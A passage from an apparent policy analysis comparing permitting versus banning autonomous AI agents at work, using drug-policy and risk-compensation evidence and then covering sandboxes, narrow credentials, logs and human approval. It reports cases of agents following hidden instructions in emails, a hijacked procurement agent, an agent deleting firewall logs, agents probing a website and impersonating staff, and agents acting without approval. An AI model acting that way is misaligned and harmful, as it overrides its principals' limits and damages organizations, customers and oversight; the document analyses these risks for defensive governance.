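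But precision doesn't help if the data are wrong. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, tried to reproduce the results and found that the origin of the Google search data couldn't be verified, the dates of the laws were incorrect and the statistical inference was invalid. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, an article in the drug policy magazine Filter, also reports that hospital data were missing for some quarters in 15 states and didn't match the original study in another 10, and that the police data showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015.

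Alexeev then corrected the errors and used a triple difference design. This design adds another comparison to the usual one between places with and without a law, to remove trends unrelated to the law. Opioid-related emergency admissions did not rise, and Alexeev told Filter that the estimate was "a very precise zero."

This removes much of the evidence that naloxone laws made drug use riskier, but it doesn't show that the laws saved lives. Emergency admissions are also only an indirect measure of behavior, because they could stay flat if people overdosed more often but friends revived more of them at home.

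Later studies of deaths don't suggest a large moral hazard effect either. Xuan and colleagues examined all 351 municipalities in Massachusetts, where pharmacies began at different times to dispense naloxone without an individual prescription. Opioid death rates were at first 9% higher than expected, though not significantly, and then fell by 16% a year relative to the earlier trend. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the death rate returned to the expected level in about six months. In an Ohio county that distributed more than 10,000 cartons of naloxone, median monthly deaths went from 28 to 26, also not a significant change, according to *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program*.

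### Measuring behavior directly

Death and hospital records reflect both the effect of a safeguard and any change in behavior. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, instead asked people in and around Melbourne how often they injected. They analyzed 933 interviews with 189 people, who all received training and a supply of naloxone during the study.

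Average injections rose from 10.0 a week before training to 12.9 after. This is weak evidence of risk compensation, because some people had more interviews before training than others and so counted more in the earlier average. When the researchers compared each person with their own earlier answers, the increase was only 4%. After they adjusted for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and other factors, it became a 9% decrease. Neither change was statistically significant. People were also no more likely to use drugs alone, which is especially dangerous because nobody is there to give them naloxone.

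The study had only 189 participants, so its adjusted estimate is consistent with anything from 31% fewer injections to 20% more. Even with a 20% increase, deaths would fall if naloxone made each injection at least 17% less likely to kill. The study can't show whether naloxone encourages people to start injecting, because all the participants already did.

Naloxone may also cause unusually little risk compensation. People can't rely on giving it to themselves during an overdose, and it can cause withdrawal, so people who use opioids want to avoid needing it. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is painless by comparison, so employees may come to rely on being able to undo mistakes more than people who use opioids rely on naloxone.

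### Needle exchanges and overdose deaths

The most troubling result for harm reduction comes from needle exchanges. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 US counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but opioid-related deaths rose by 21.6%. In the main model, that is about one fewer HIV diagnosis and two more deaths a year per 100,000 people.

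Packham suggests that syringe exchanges make injecting cheaper, introduce people to other users and stronger drugs, and may signal that the police will be lenient. The increase in deaths came mostly from exchanges that opened in 2013 or later, when fentanyl was spreading. The estimated effect on deaths was an increase in all 105 variations of the analysis, and it was significant at the 5% level in 76. The effect on HIV was less consistent, with a reduction in 95 variations.

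Critics responded that the exchanges didn't cause the deaths. In *Needle and syringe programmes save lives*, Clark (2023), a former prime minister of New Zealand who chairs the Global Commission on Drug Policy, calls the study an outlier among decades of research. Clark also raises survivorship bias, as does McKenna, who reviewed the study for the R Street Institute, a think tank. The data came from a 2017 directory, which could omit exchanges that had already closed. If exchanges survived mainly where drug use was getting worse, they would appear to cause the problem they were responding to. However, Packham could find only two closures, so survivorship bias seems unlikely to explain much.

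McKenna also notes that some exchanges operated informally before they officially opened. By itself, that would usually make the effect of an opening look smaller, because less changed on that date.

A better objection is that fentanyl reached different places at different times. Zoorob and colleagues, who raised the same issue in their study of Oregon, found that the sharpest increase came in late 2014 in parts of New England but not until early 2021 in Oregon. Packham's main model compares counties within the same state and year, so it accounts for differences between states but not between counties within a state. Local officials may have opened exchanges because they saw fentanyl arriving.

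Deaths followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the exchanges opened, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But fentanyl can take over a local market quickly, so earlier trends might give no warning. Nobody appears to have reanalyzed Packham's data with a local measure of fentanyl, so the result remains a serious concern but isn't settled. In 2026, the University of Colorado Anschutz reported a simulation with the opposite result, in which cuts to syringe programs raised overdose deaths by up to 6.9%. That result depends on what the simulation's designers assumed the programs do, so it can't resolve the dispute.

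If Packham is right, it is because sterile syringes don't prevent overdoses. In the formula, s equals h for that kind of harm, so even a small amount of new use increases deaths. Similarly, if an approved route prevented deletions but not leaks, leaks would rise with every new run. An organization should therefore check the break-even condition separately for each serious kind of incident, instead of relying on one average rate.

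### Who bears the loss when an approved agent fails

If an approved agent leaks customers' records, the customers lose their privacy and the company usually pays any compensation. A ban may not protect the company from liability if its staff use agents anyway to do their jobs. In many legal systems, employers are liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employee disobeyed instructions. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company was liable after its driver obstructed a rival's bus, although it had told its drivers not to.

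Approval mainly shifts blame within the organization. An employee whose hidden agent deletes a database has broken a rule and could be dismissed. If the agent was approved, the employee can reasonably say that the company chose the tool and decided what it could access.

Permission could make people less careful, but it depends on how the company responds to incidents. Suppose a company bans agents, and an employee who secretly uses one sees the punishment for an incident as equivalent to losing $10,000. If the company has a 20% chance of tracing the incident to the employee, the expected penalty is $2,000. With an approved agent and good logs, that chance might be 90%. If the company never holds users of approved agents responsible, the expected penalty is zero, and moral hazard is a real problem. If it imposes a penalty equivalent to $5,000 for carelessness, the expected penalty is $4,500,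 and the employee has more reason to be careful than under the ban. These numbers are invented, but they show that permission doesn't have to weaken personal responsibility.

Research on driving suggests that the effect of protecting people from risk depends on how they are protected. Doleac and Mukherjee cite Cohen and Einav, who found that any extra risk-taking by drivers who wore seat belts was small compared with the safety benefit. They also cite Cohen and Dehejia, who found that car insurance led to a large increase in traffic deaths. A seat belt protects the driver's body, while insurance pays for the damage. By analogy, access limits on an agent may lead to less harm than a promise that the company will absorb every loss.

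The company shouldn't put all the responsibility on the user either. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, who that is depends on what caused the accident.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent had permission to delete records but never needed it | Whoever set up the approved route |
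| A malicious email gave the agent hidden instructions | The security team or the vendor |
| The user gave the agent customer data despite a clear warning | The user |
| The user confirmed a harmful action without reading it | The user if such requests are rare, or the route's designer if there are dozens a day |
| An unnecessary agent ran every hour until it broke something | The manager of the team that scheduled it |

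By this standard, the Meta engineer whose in-house agent posted an answer without approval deserves little of the blame. The people who built the tool could have made it ask before posting. The colleague who acted on the answer without checking it bears some responsibility too, though the company's approval of the agent may have made its advice seem more trustworthy.

### Evidence from computer security

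ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, warns that employees may accept more risk if they know their organization has firewalls, antivirus software and automatic backups. The warning applies an argument that the economist Sam Peltzman made about car safety in 1975. The warning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of this effect in offices.

Researchers have studied home users more closely. *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016) examined whether people with antivirus software take other risks, such as visiting unsafe sites or declining security updates. Some participants' comments fit that idea. One wrote that they needed antivirus because they visited many websites for work that they didn't fully trust. But this person may have installed the software because of the risky sites, rather than visiting them because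 of the software.

Jardine's *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* surveyed 1,072 people to test the theory that new security products can make things worse in the short run and have little or no effect in the long run. The answers were consistent with parts of the theory. But it is hard to establish the order of events from a survey like this, because people who have had a virus are more likely to buy protection.

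The theory is a version of risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behavior until their risk returns to a level they are comfortable with. This is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, which may cancel only part of a safeguard's benefit. If risk homeostasis fully applied to agents, s would rise until it equaled h, and no approved route could reduce incidents. *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, by Renaud and Warkentin, discusses why the effect is hard to confirm.

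Employees seem unlikely to offset a safeguard so exactly. They would have to know how much risk they were taking, and few could estimate the chance that an agent will obey a malicious web page. They also wouldn't notice many of the limits on an approved agent. Someone who doesn't know that the agent's account can't delete records has no reason to become careless about deletion. Protections that work in the background therefore have an advantage over ones that the company advertises to its staff.

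### How much new use to expect

No study appears to have counted agent runs before and after an organization approved agents, but surveys give a rough idea of how many people might start using AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, about 73% of employees already used AI at work, while about 4% didn't and gave lack of approval as one reason. If everyone in the 4% started after approval, the number of users would grow by only about 5%.

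That figure is mostly about chatbots, and it probably understates the effect for agents. Far more people already use chatbots, so fewer are left to start. Employees may also hesitate to install an agent on their own but be willing to use one that the IT department has set up. Official training and encouragement would increase use further, and a company that pays for agent licenses will probably want people to use them.

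The survey also can't show how many runs each person would start. Someone who secretly uses an agent once a day has to avoid notice and may be paying for it personally. Approval removes both limits, so it seems safer to plan for a large increase in runs per person, even at a company where nearly everyone who wants an agent already has one.

### Remedies that could push use back into hiding

An organization can limit new use directly by capping the number of runs for each employee or team. In the example, a total cap of 3,500 approved runs a week would allow the 700 that moved and 2,800 new ones, so permission would cause no more incidents than the ban.

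The trouble is that some employees who reach the limit will switch to a hidden agent. Suppose a budget blocks B approved runs and a fraction g of them happen anyway in secret. The budget prevents Bs incidents and causes gBh new ones, so it reduces incidents only if

g < s/h

If approved runs are five times safer than hidden ones, the budget increases total risk when more than one in five blocked runs are carried out in secret. If approved runs are 20 times safer, the threshold falls to one in 20. Budgets therefore make the most sense where the approved route isn't much safer than hidden use, or where the blocked runs have so little value that nobody would bother to hide them, such as an hourly inbox check that no one reads. A company could also leave read-only runs unlimited and limit only those that can change or send something.

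Holding users partly responsible gives them a reason to check an agent's work, but if the penalty is too high, employees are safer hiding their use. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for an incident with a hidden agent was $2,000. The $5,000 penalty on the approved route encouraged more care, but it also made an approved incident cost the employee more than a hidden one. To avoid this when approved incidents have a 90% chance of being traced, the penalty would have to stay below about $2,200, less than a quarter of the penalty for hidden use. The exact figure doesn't matter much, and approved incidents should be rarer, which leaves some room for a higher penalty. Still, penalties should be milder when logs are better, because an employee on the approved route is so much more likely to face them.

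Penalties should depend on what the user did rather than on how much damage followed. Two employees may approve a deletion request without reading it, and only one may lose anything important. If the company punishes only that employee, people learn to hide losses. The company could instead penalize employees for ignoring a clear warning or sharing the agent's login, and take responsibility for honest mistakes that employees report quickly.

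Charging losses to the team that ran the agent puts pressure on managers, who decide how much work to give agents and how much time people have to check it. However, a manager who expects a $50,000 charge has a reason to hide the incident, and a small team could lose its whole budget to one unlucky incident. Insurers handle a similar problem with a deductible, where the customer pays the first part of each loss. A team might pay the first $2,000 and a central fund the rest, with the team's share waived if it reports the incident within a day. The waiver weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, but it may be worth it if early reports keep losses small.

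A company could also charge teams for the expected loss of each run, whether or not anything goes wrong. For the invented company, that came to $2 a run. Teams would stop running agents for trivial tasks, and they would gain nothing by concealing an incident. But they would save $2 every time they used a hidden agent instead. A company that charges for approved runs therefore has to block hidden agents or make the approved agent useful enough that teams will pay the $2.

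## Choosing which uses to prohibit

An organization can set different policies for different agents, such as permitting one that drafts code and forbidding one that pays invoices. The drug studies are only a limited guide to which uses to forbid, because an employer has powers over its staff that a government doesn't have over people who use drugs.

### How a workplace differs from drug policy

Employers can enforce a ban more easily than governments can, since they control work laptops and accounts. Unlike people who stop using opioids, employees who give up agents don't go through withdrawal, though they have to go back to doing tasks such as sorting email by hand. They may still feel strong pressure to break the rule if managers set deadlines that only people with agents can meet.

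The threat of dismissal is less clearly an advantage, because it deters some employees from using agents but gives those who use them anyway a reason to conceal incidents.

Customers never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to give incidents more weight. That favors a ban only where banning the use would lead to fewer incidents than permitting it.

Employers can often supply a safer substitute, and this difference from drug policy weakens the case for a ban more than any other. An employer can issue an agent account that can't delete files, whereas no health department can issue heroin that can't cause an overdose. However, the substitute doesn't have to be an agent. If an employee wants an agent only to compile the same report every Monday, an ordinary script may do the job, and the organization then loses very little by prohibiting that use.

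### Evidence that bans reduce use

The strongest evidence that a ban can reduce a popular activity comes from alcohol Prohibition in the United States (1920–1933). Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel) estimated drinking from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. Consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. By this estimate, Prohibition still prevented about a third of drinking in its later years, although people often call it a failure.

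The rebound changes the result of the break-even formula. In the invented company, approved runs are five times safer than hidden ones, and 70% of hidden use would move to an approved route. If blocking left 30% of hidden use, the ban would become the better policy once permission added more than 350 new runs a week. If blocking left 65%, that threshold would rise to 1,575. A company that judged its ban only by the first few months might therefore overrate it.

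Other estimates are less favorable to bans. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron) found that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis by about 10–20%. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, so the heaviest drinkers may have cut back less than everyone else. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation, with some support in the data, is that illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations, so prices didn't rise much. That is a discouraging precedent for banning agents, since many of them are free.

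A ban can also make the remaining use more dangerous. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that deaths from accidents that didn't involve cars fell by 11.6% when cities ended Prohibition. These deaths include accidental poisonings, and the paper links the fall to the adulterated alcohol that people drank under the ban. If 65% of use survives a ban, the ban increases incidents once that use becomes more than about 1.5 times as dangerous. For agents, this could happen if employees who can't get a reputable tool download a malicious imitation. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that attackers publish harmful agents under names similar to those of real ones.

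An employer can enforce a ban with a list of permitted programs, which had no equivalent under Prohibition. The IT department doesn't have to recognize each new agent to block it. Among the Australian infrastructure operators described earlier, the only one that reported no hidden AI use had blocked unapproved tools comprehensively. There don't appear to be any published measurements of how many agent runs such a list prevents, but it is easy to see where it would fail:

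- If the list includes a program that runs other code, such as Python, employees can use that program to run an agent they wrote themselves.
- Some agents run on the vendor's servers, and employees reach them through an ordinary website.
- A program already on the list may gain agent features in an update.

A strict list should therefore work much better for a payroll clerk, who needs perhaps a dozen programs, than for a software developer.

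Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), of Google Cloud's security office, argue in *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward* that none of this will be enough. They describe dozens of security leaders who have reacted to consumer agents by trying to block them entirely. They say blocking earlier AI tools was ineffective and often led to more hidden use, and they "presume" the same will happen with agents.

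"Permitting or Prohibiting Autonomous AI Agents in Organizations: A Harm Reduction Analysis" offers no data on how much use continued after blocking. It acknowledges that the threat from hidden agents had "yet to materialize" at the time, so it illustrates the threat with three invented scenarios. The figures it cites concern the benefits of AI, such as a study of 4,867 software developers which found that those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks a week. That finding is a reason to want agents, but it doesn't show that employees will get around a block.

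Google also sells the approved business agents that Chuvakin and Kaganovich recommend, though this doesn't make them wrong. They fairly criticize companies for relying on old-fashioned firewalls, which monitor network traffic rather than programs, but this is an argument against only one kind of blocking. They also treat blocking as a failure if some people get around it, but under the break-even formula, a ban that stops most hidden use can be the better policy.

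### Conditions that favor prohibition

As the break-even formula showed, permission can't win, even without any new use, if blocking leaves too little hidden use to replace. With e as the fraction of hidden use that survives the blocking, the ban wins or ties when

e ≤ s/h

A ban can meet this condition if enforcement works well, which makes e small, or if the approved route is little safer than hidden use, which brings s/h close to 1. If approved runs are five times safer, the ban has to stop at least 80% of hidden use to cause less harm than permission, regardless of how much new use permission would bring. If they are only 1.5 times safer, it has to stop at least a third. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that Prohibition never stopped 80% of drinking but stopped about a third even in its weakest years.

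An approved route is probably not much safer when the task requires dangerous access. A company can remove an agent's power to delete files if its job is to summarize them, but an agent that sends payments must be able to send them. The route may also depend on human checks that nobody has time to do. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An organization whose safety case for an agent depends on reviewers it doesn't have should assume that s is close to h.

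Very large or irreversible losses can also justify a ban, because small risks add up over many runs. Suppose each approved run has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss that would bankrupt the company. With 5,000 runs a week, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^260,000 ≈ 23%

Few owners would accept that loss, however much time the agents saved. But if people ignore a ban, the company is exposed to the same loss with fewer safeguards.

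Prohibitions are often easiest to enforce on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Only a handful of a company's thousands of employees can change the main database or release a large payment, and they do both through accounts that the company controls. The company can protect those accounts without detecting agents, for example by requiring a person to touch a physical security key before each change or payment. This is much more reliable than searching every laptop for software that might be an agent.

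If the law forbids a use, the organization has to forbid it too, whatever the comparison of incidents shows. In one of Chuvakin and Kaganovich's scenarios, a marketing manager has an agent search the web for customers' birth dates, political affiliations and health discussions, then copies the results into the company's database, in violation of privacy law. Chuvakin and Kaganovich suggest that an approved agent with appropriate safeguards could have reduced the risk, but the safeguards would have had to stop it from collecting the data, because an approved agent that collected the same data would break the same law.

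### Five uses

The table applies these conditions to five common uses. Another organization could reasonably decide differently, so the last column lists the facts that would matter most.

| Use | Decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting code in an isolated copy | Permit | The copy contains passwords or real customer data |
| Reading a shared mailbox | Permit for routine mailboxes, with no ability to send | The mailbox holds confidential material, or the agent can pass information outside |
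| Changing a production database | Prohibit, but let the agent draft the change | The data are easy to rebuild and nobody depends on them hour by hour |
| Moving money | Prohibit, but let the agent prepare payments | A hard limit keeps the largest possible loss small |
| Handling patient records | Prohibit unless the organization has approved a specific system for it | Legal clearance, a suitable contract and access limited to the task |

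Drafting code in an isolated copy of the codebase is the clearest case for permission. The agent can't reach live systems, and if it ruins the copy, the developer can delete it and start again. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because developers need programs that run arbitrary code. The main remaining danger is that bad code gets into the real product, so someone other than the agent has to review it first. Companies already require this review for code that people write.

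A shared mailbox is a harder case because anyone can send it an email, including an attacker. The joint guidance describes a phishing email with hidden instructions that make an agent download malware. Preventing an agent from sending email would prevent the mistake in another of Google's invented scenarios, where a sales director's agent misreads a client's message about a confidential restructuring and sends a reply that includes details from it.

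Removing the send button isn't enough, because an agent that can read a mailbox and open web pages could leak a message by putting its text into a web address. The company should block both routes. It might let the agent write drafts for a person to send, but people don't always read drafts carefully. In the third Google scenario, an agent fills the draft folders of dozens of financial advisors with alarming messages, and several advisors send them without noticing the problem. A mailbox for delivery questions is a sensible place to start, but one for personnel complaints is not.

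A company can prohibit agents from making changes directly to its production database, the live one that customers and staff depend on, and still keep most of the benefit of using them. The agent can write a change and test it on a copy, which usually takes longer than running the final command, and a database administrator can then read the change and run it. Restoring a damaged database from a backup can take hours and lose whatever customers entered since the backup was made. The guidance calls for human approval before an agent deletes critical records. Keeping the database password away from the agent is stricter, but it also protects the company when the agent acts without asking.

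Moving money meets more of the conditions for a ban. A payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover, attackers have an obvious motive, and an approved agent would need the same dangerous power as a hidden one. The guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. This triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

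An agent can still match invoices to orders and fill in payment forms, leaving a person to release each payment. As an exception, the agent could issue small refunds without a person's release. If the payment system limits the agent to 20 refunds a day, each of at most $50 and only to the card that made the purchase, the agent can't lose more than $1,000 a day. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because the agent might ignore an instruction.

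An agent that only reads patient records can still expose them, and a hospital can't undo a disclosure the way it can restore a deleted record from a backup. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any outside company that handles patient information on its behalf. No such contract covers an agent on an employee's personal account, so the hospital has to forbid using one with patient records. In the meantime, staff can use fictional records to test whether an agent would be useful.

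### Official restrictions and Gartner's advice

The joint guidance, which is advice rather than law, would exclude most of these uses more firmly. It would limit agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks," which leaves out patient records and probably payments and production databases. It also explains how to add human approval to high-stakes actions, though this limit would rule them out. That advice is presumably for organizations that will go further than the agencies recommend, so it is a kind of harm reduction.

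In the US Senate, staff may use three chatbots but not agents, as of September 2026. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) describes an explicit ban and quotes a rule that platforms can't independently access Senate drives, email or other resources. The evidence for that rule is weak. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* cites a Senate notice that uses nearly the same words, but only to describe what Microsoft's Copilot does. The original NPR story, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026), says only that Senate offices "are not authorized" to use the more advanced tools. The effect on staff is much the same, but the restriction seems to come from a list of approved tools rather than a specific decision about agents.

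For some employees, China's restrictions on OpenClaw covered personal phones that used the company's network as well as office computers, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the country's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. These reports date from March 2026, and it isn't clear whether the restrictions have changed since.

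A newer American order applies to one company's AI, whether or not it is an agent. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to stop using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026). The order covers a simple DeepSeek chatbot but not an agent built on another company's model.

The best-known private advice to block agents comes from Gartner, which recommended in December 2025 that companies block AI browsers. These are web browsers with an AI sidebar and an agent that can click, fill in forms and make purchases on sites where the user is already logged in. Gartner worries that employees will use them to complete mandatory cybersecurity training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists other dangers, including hidden instructions on web pages,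 stolen credentials and expensive mistaken purchases.

Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers only until they can manage the risks, which is less absolute than the headlines suggest. *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, a summary of news coverage, also describes an exception. A company can assess the AI service behind a browser and, if the risk is acceptable, allow the browser and teach employees to keep highly sensitive pages closed while using it. Otherwise, it should block installation.

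Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread through companies. Widespread use would make a ban more disruptive, but it doesn't show that blocking fails. A separate AI browser is one of the easier agents to block because employees have to install it and its name is recognizable. Blocking gets harder when an ordinary browser adds the same features. Gartner's advice is also a year old, so a company should reassess the current products before relying on it.

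### What an enforced ban needs

A company that bans any of these uses should start by blocking it in a way that suits the use. For payments and databases, this mostly means protecting the accounts. For agents in general, it means a list of permitted programs, a filter for websites that host agents, and a rule that only company devices can sign in to company accounts. The company also has to look for banned software inside other products. For example, the DeepSeek order covers applications that other companies built on DeepSeek's technology, which an agency could easily miss if it searched only for the name.

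Employees also need another way to do the work. The Senate gave each employee a free license for ChatGPT or Gemini, and staff can also use Copilot. These tools are good substitutes for someone who wants help with a briefing, but not for someone who wants an agent to clear an inbox. Before banning an agent, a manager should ask what people were using it for. The joint guidance sensibly suggests that organizations consider reducing or eliminating low-value work instead of automating it. For example, a company can cancel a weekly report if it finds that an employee built a hidden agent to write it and nobody reads it.

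Finally, the company needs to learn about past use, because a ban doesn't remove the passwords an agent stored or the scripts it left running. According to Bloomberg Law, the Chinese notices that asked for reports of OpenClaw did so to allow security checks and possible removal. But an employee who expects to be fired for admitting to using an agent will probably delete it and say nothing, and then nobody will check what it had access to.

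A company could instead give employees 30 days to report agents they have used, without penalty for the use itself. Each report should cover which accounts the agent could reach, what it changed and whether any part of it is still running. The security team can then replace the passwords and shut down the scripts. The offer shouldn't protect someone who stole data, and the company can't promise to keep every report secret, because it may have to tell customers about a leak. It should explain both limits at the start, since employees who discover them later are unlikely to trust the next offer.

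After the 30 days, the company can penalize new violations, but it should keep some protection for people who report an incident promptly.

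## Building an approved route that people will use

For uses that an organization doesn't prohibit, an approved route has to compete with hidden agents that employees can install in minutes. Government cybersecurity agencies have published detailed advice on running agents safely, but most of it is for organizations that have already decided to deploy them. It deals much less with persuading employees to give up the agents they already have.

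### Registering and sorting requests

An employee who wants to use an agent should first fill out a short form that names the agent, its task, the accounts it needs and the person responsible. With that information, the security team knows what to shut down if an agent misbehaves or someone discovers a flaw in it. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents, denying access to any agent that isn't in it, and regularly checking it against the agents actually running.

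Registration fails if it takes too long. Suppose 200 people at a 500-person company apply in the first week, and each application takes 20 minutes to review. That is about 67 hours of work, and some of the last applicants will have installed an agent before they get an answer. The company could promise an answer within two working days and approve a standard low-risk setup in advance, so that most applicants can start immediately. If reviewers miss the deadline, a risky request should go to someone more senior rather than be approved automatically.

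A registry also misses whatever people don't declare. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) advises public bodies to write usage policies that cover AI tools already in informal use. This suggests inviting employees to register the agents they already run before promoting anything new. The registration form should allow several tools for one task, because many people use more than one. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's finding that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments.

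Reviewers can sort requests by how sensitive the data are and how easily the company could undo the agent's actions. The table shows one way to do this for uses the company hasn't already excluded.

| Data the agent can reach | Everything it can do is easy to undo | It can do something that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Public or invented | Immediate approval | Immediate approval, but a person confirms each such action |
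| Ordinary internal | Immediate approval, with few outside connections | Review within two days, and a person confirms each such action |
| Confidential, or about customers | Review within two days, with read-only access to named files | Review by a senior security person, who usually refuses |

Sorting requests lets reviewers focus on the ones that could do the most damage. It goes wrong if they judge a request by the task rather than by the access it gives the agent. In the Australian case that GovTech Review described, an agent booking a gym class, which sounds easy to undo, took a stranger off a waiting list and couldn't put them back. Reviewers should look at everything the agent's account allows, including actions that nobody plans to take.

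### An isolated environment

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to run agents in sandboxes at all times. A sandbox limits the damage from both mistakes and prompt injection, because the agent can't delete or send data it has no access to.

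The NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, from the lowest, where the agent can connect to anything, to the highest, where it has no outside access and uses a model that runs locally. NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to limit outgoing connections to trusted addresses. Otherwise, an attacker who tricks the agent could take remote control of the machine or copy data out of it.

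A completely isolated agent would be useless to someone who wants help with today's email. Most office tasks need a sandbox that blocks all connections except the few the task requires. If the agent needs to reach another address, a proxy (a program that relays its traffic) can hold the request until a person approves it.

These limits protect outsiders too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents that another company was evaluating probed the research group's site and impersonated staff in October 2026. The agents didn't access any private data. A short list of permitted addresses would probably have kept them off the site.

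Sandboxes can still fail. An attacker might trick an agent into uploading files to the attacker's own account on a permitted file-sharing site, which would look like normal traffic. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when someone is around to intervene.

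### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Each agent should have its own account, separate from the employee's, with only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC recommends giving agents credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. For high-impact actions, the joint guidance recommends issuing credentials only at the moment the agent needs them.

Short-lived passwords mainly protect against theft, because a stolen password that expires within an hour gives an attacker little time to use it. They do little to stop an agent from deleting a database by mistake, which can take seconds. Preventing that requires removing the agent's permission to delete.

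Destructive mistakes seem to be much more common than misused credentials. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving and classifies 17.2% as destructive actions and 1.4% as credential misuse. Nobody has verified these reports, and they may undercount credential misuse because users are more likely to notice a missing folder than a misused password.

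A proxy can also add the password to each request without showing it to the agent. The agent then can't leak the password, and an employee can't copy it into a hidden agent. Employees would barely notice this safeguard, which is a big advantage because the approved route has to attract them.

Permissions often become too broad because narrow ones are inconvenient. In the joint guidance's hypothetical procurement case, the organization gives its agent wide access "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. In another scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. When a malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, it installs the patch and deletes the logs, although the insider had no right to delete them.

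To prevent this, the system should check every request against the permissions of both the agent and the person instructing it. This resembles zero trust, an approach set out by the US standards agency NIST, in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network.

### Logs and notice to staff

Logs rarely stop an agent's first mistake, but they help people notice it, undo it and work out what happened. The NCSC recommends keeping transcripts of the agent's work alongside records of its network traffic and access, ideally in a form that nobody can alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should have no write access to logs and a person should review any request to delete them.

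The most common problem is probably that nobody reads the logs. Agents produce long, repetitive records, and harmful actions can look routine when they come from a trusted account. A company could set alerts for a few events, such as a blocked action or the deletion of more than 50 files, instead of asking someone to read everything.

Transcripts also create a privacy risk because they may contain anything the agent read, including customer records and private messages. An attacker who gets into the log store could find more there than on any single laptop.

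Employees may avoid a route that records everything they do. Someone who wants help writing a request for medical leave has good reason to use a hidden agent if their manager can read the transcript. The company should therefore tell staff, before they start:

- what it records, and what it doesn't
- who can read the transcripts, and for what reasons
- how long it keeps them
- whether it will use them to judge anyone's performance

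Employers may also be legally required to tell staff about monitoring. EU data protection law generally requires this, and requires the monitoring to be proportionate to its purpose. A reasonable policy might let the security team open transcripts only to investigate an incident or alert, and require most transcripts to be deleted after 90 days. The policy will soon fail if managers start using transcripts to complain about how slowly people work.

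Outside the approved route, a company can collect much less. The detector that Canale and Soulis built never reads the content of anyone's work or blocks a program. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice they must acknowledge. Combining full transcripts on the approved route with this lighter detection elsewhere seems reasonable, but the company would then watch the people who follow the rules more closely than the people who don't, so the approved route needs to offer something in return.

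### Human approval for irreversible actions

Requiring a person's approval can stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to the wrong client. The joint guidance advises organizations to decide in advance which actions need approval, instead of leaving that decision to the agent.

The account or tool that carries out deletions should block them until a person approves. Instructing the agent to "ask me before deleting anything" isn't enough. The NCSC warns that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when the software compresses its earlier context to save space.

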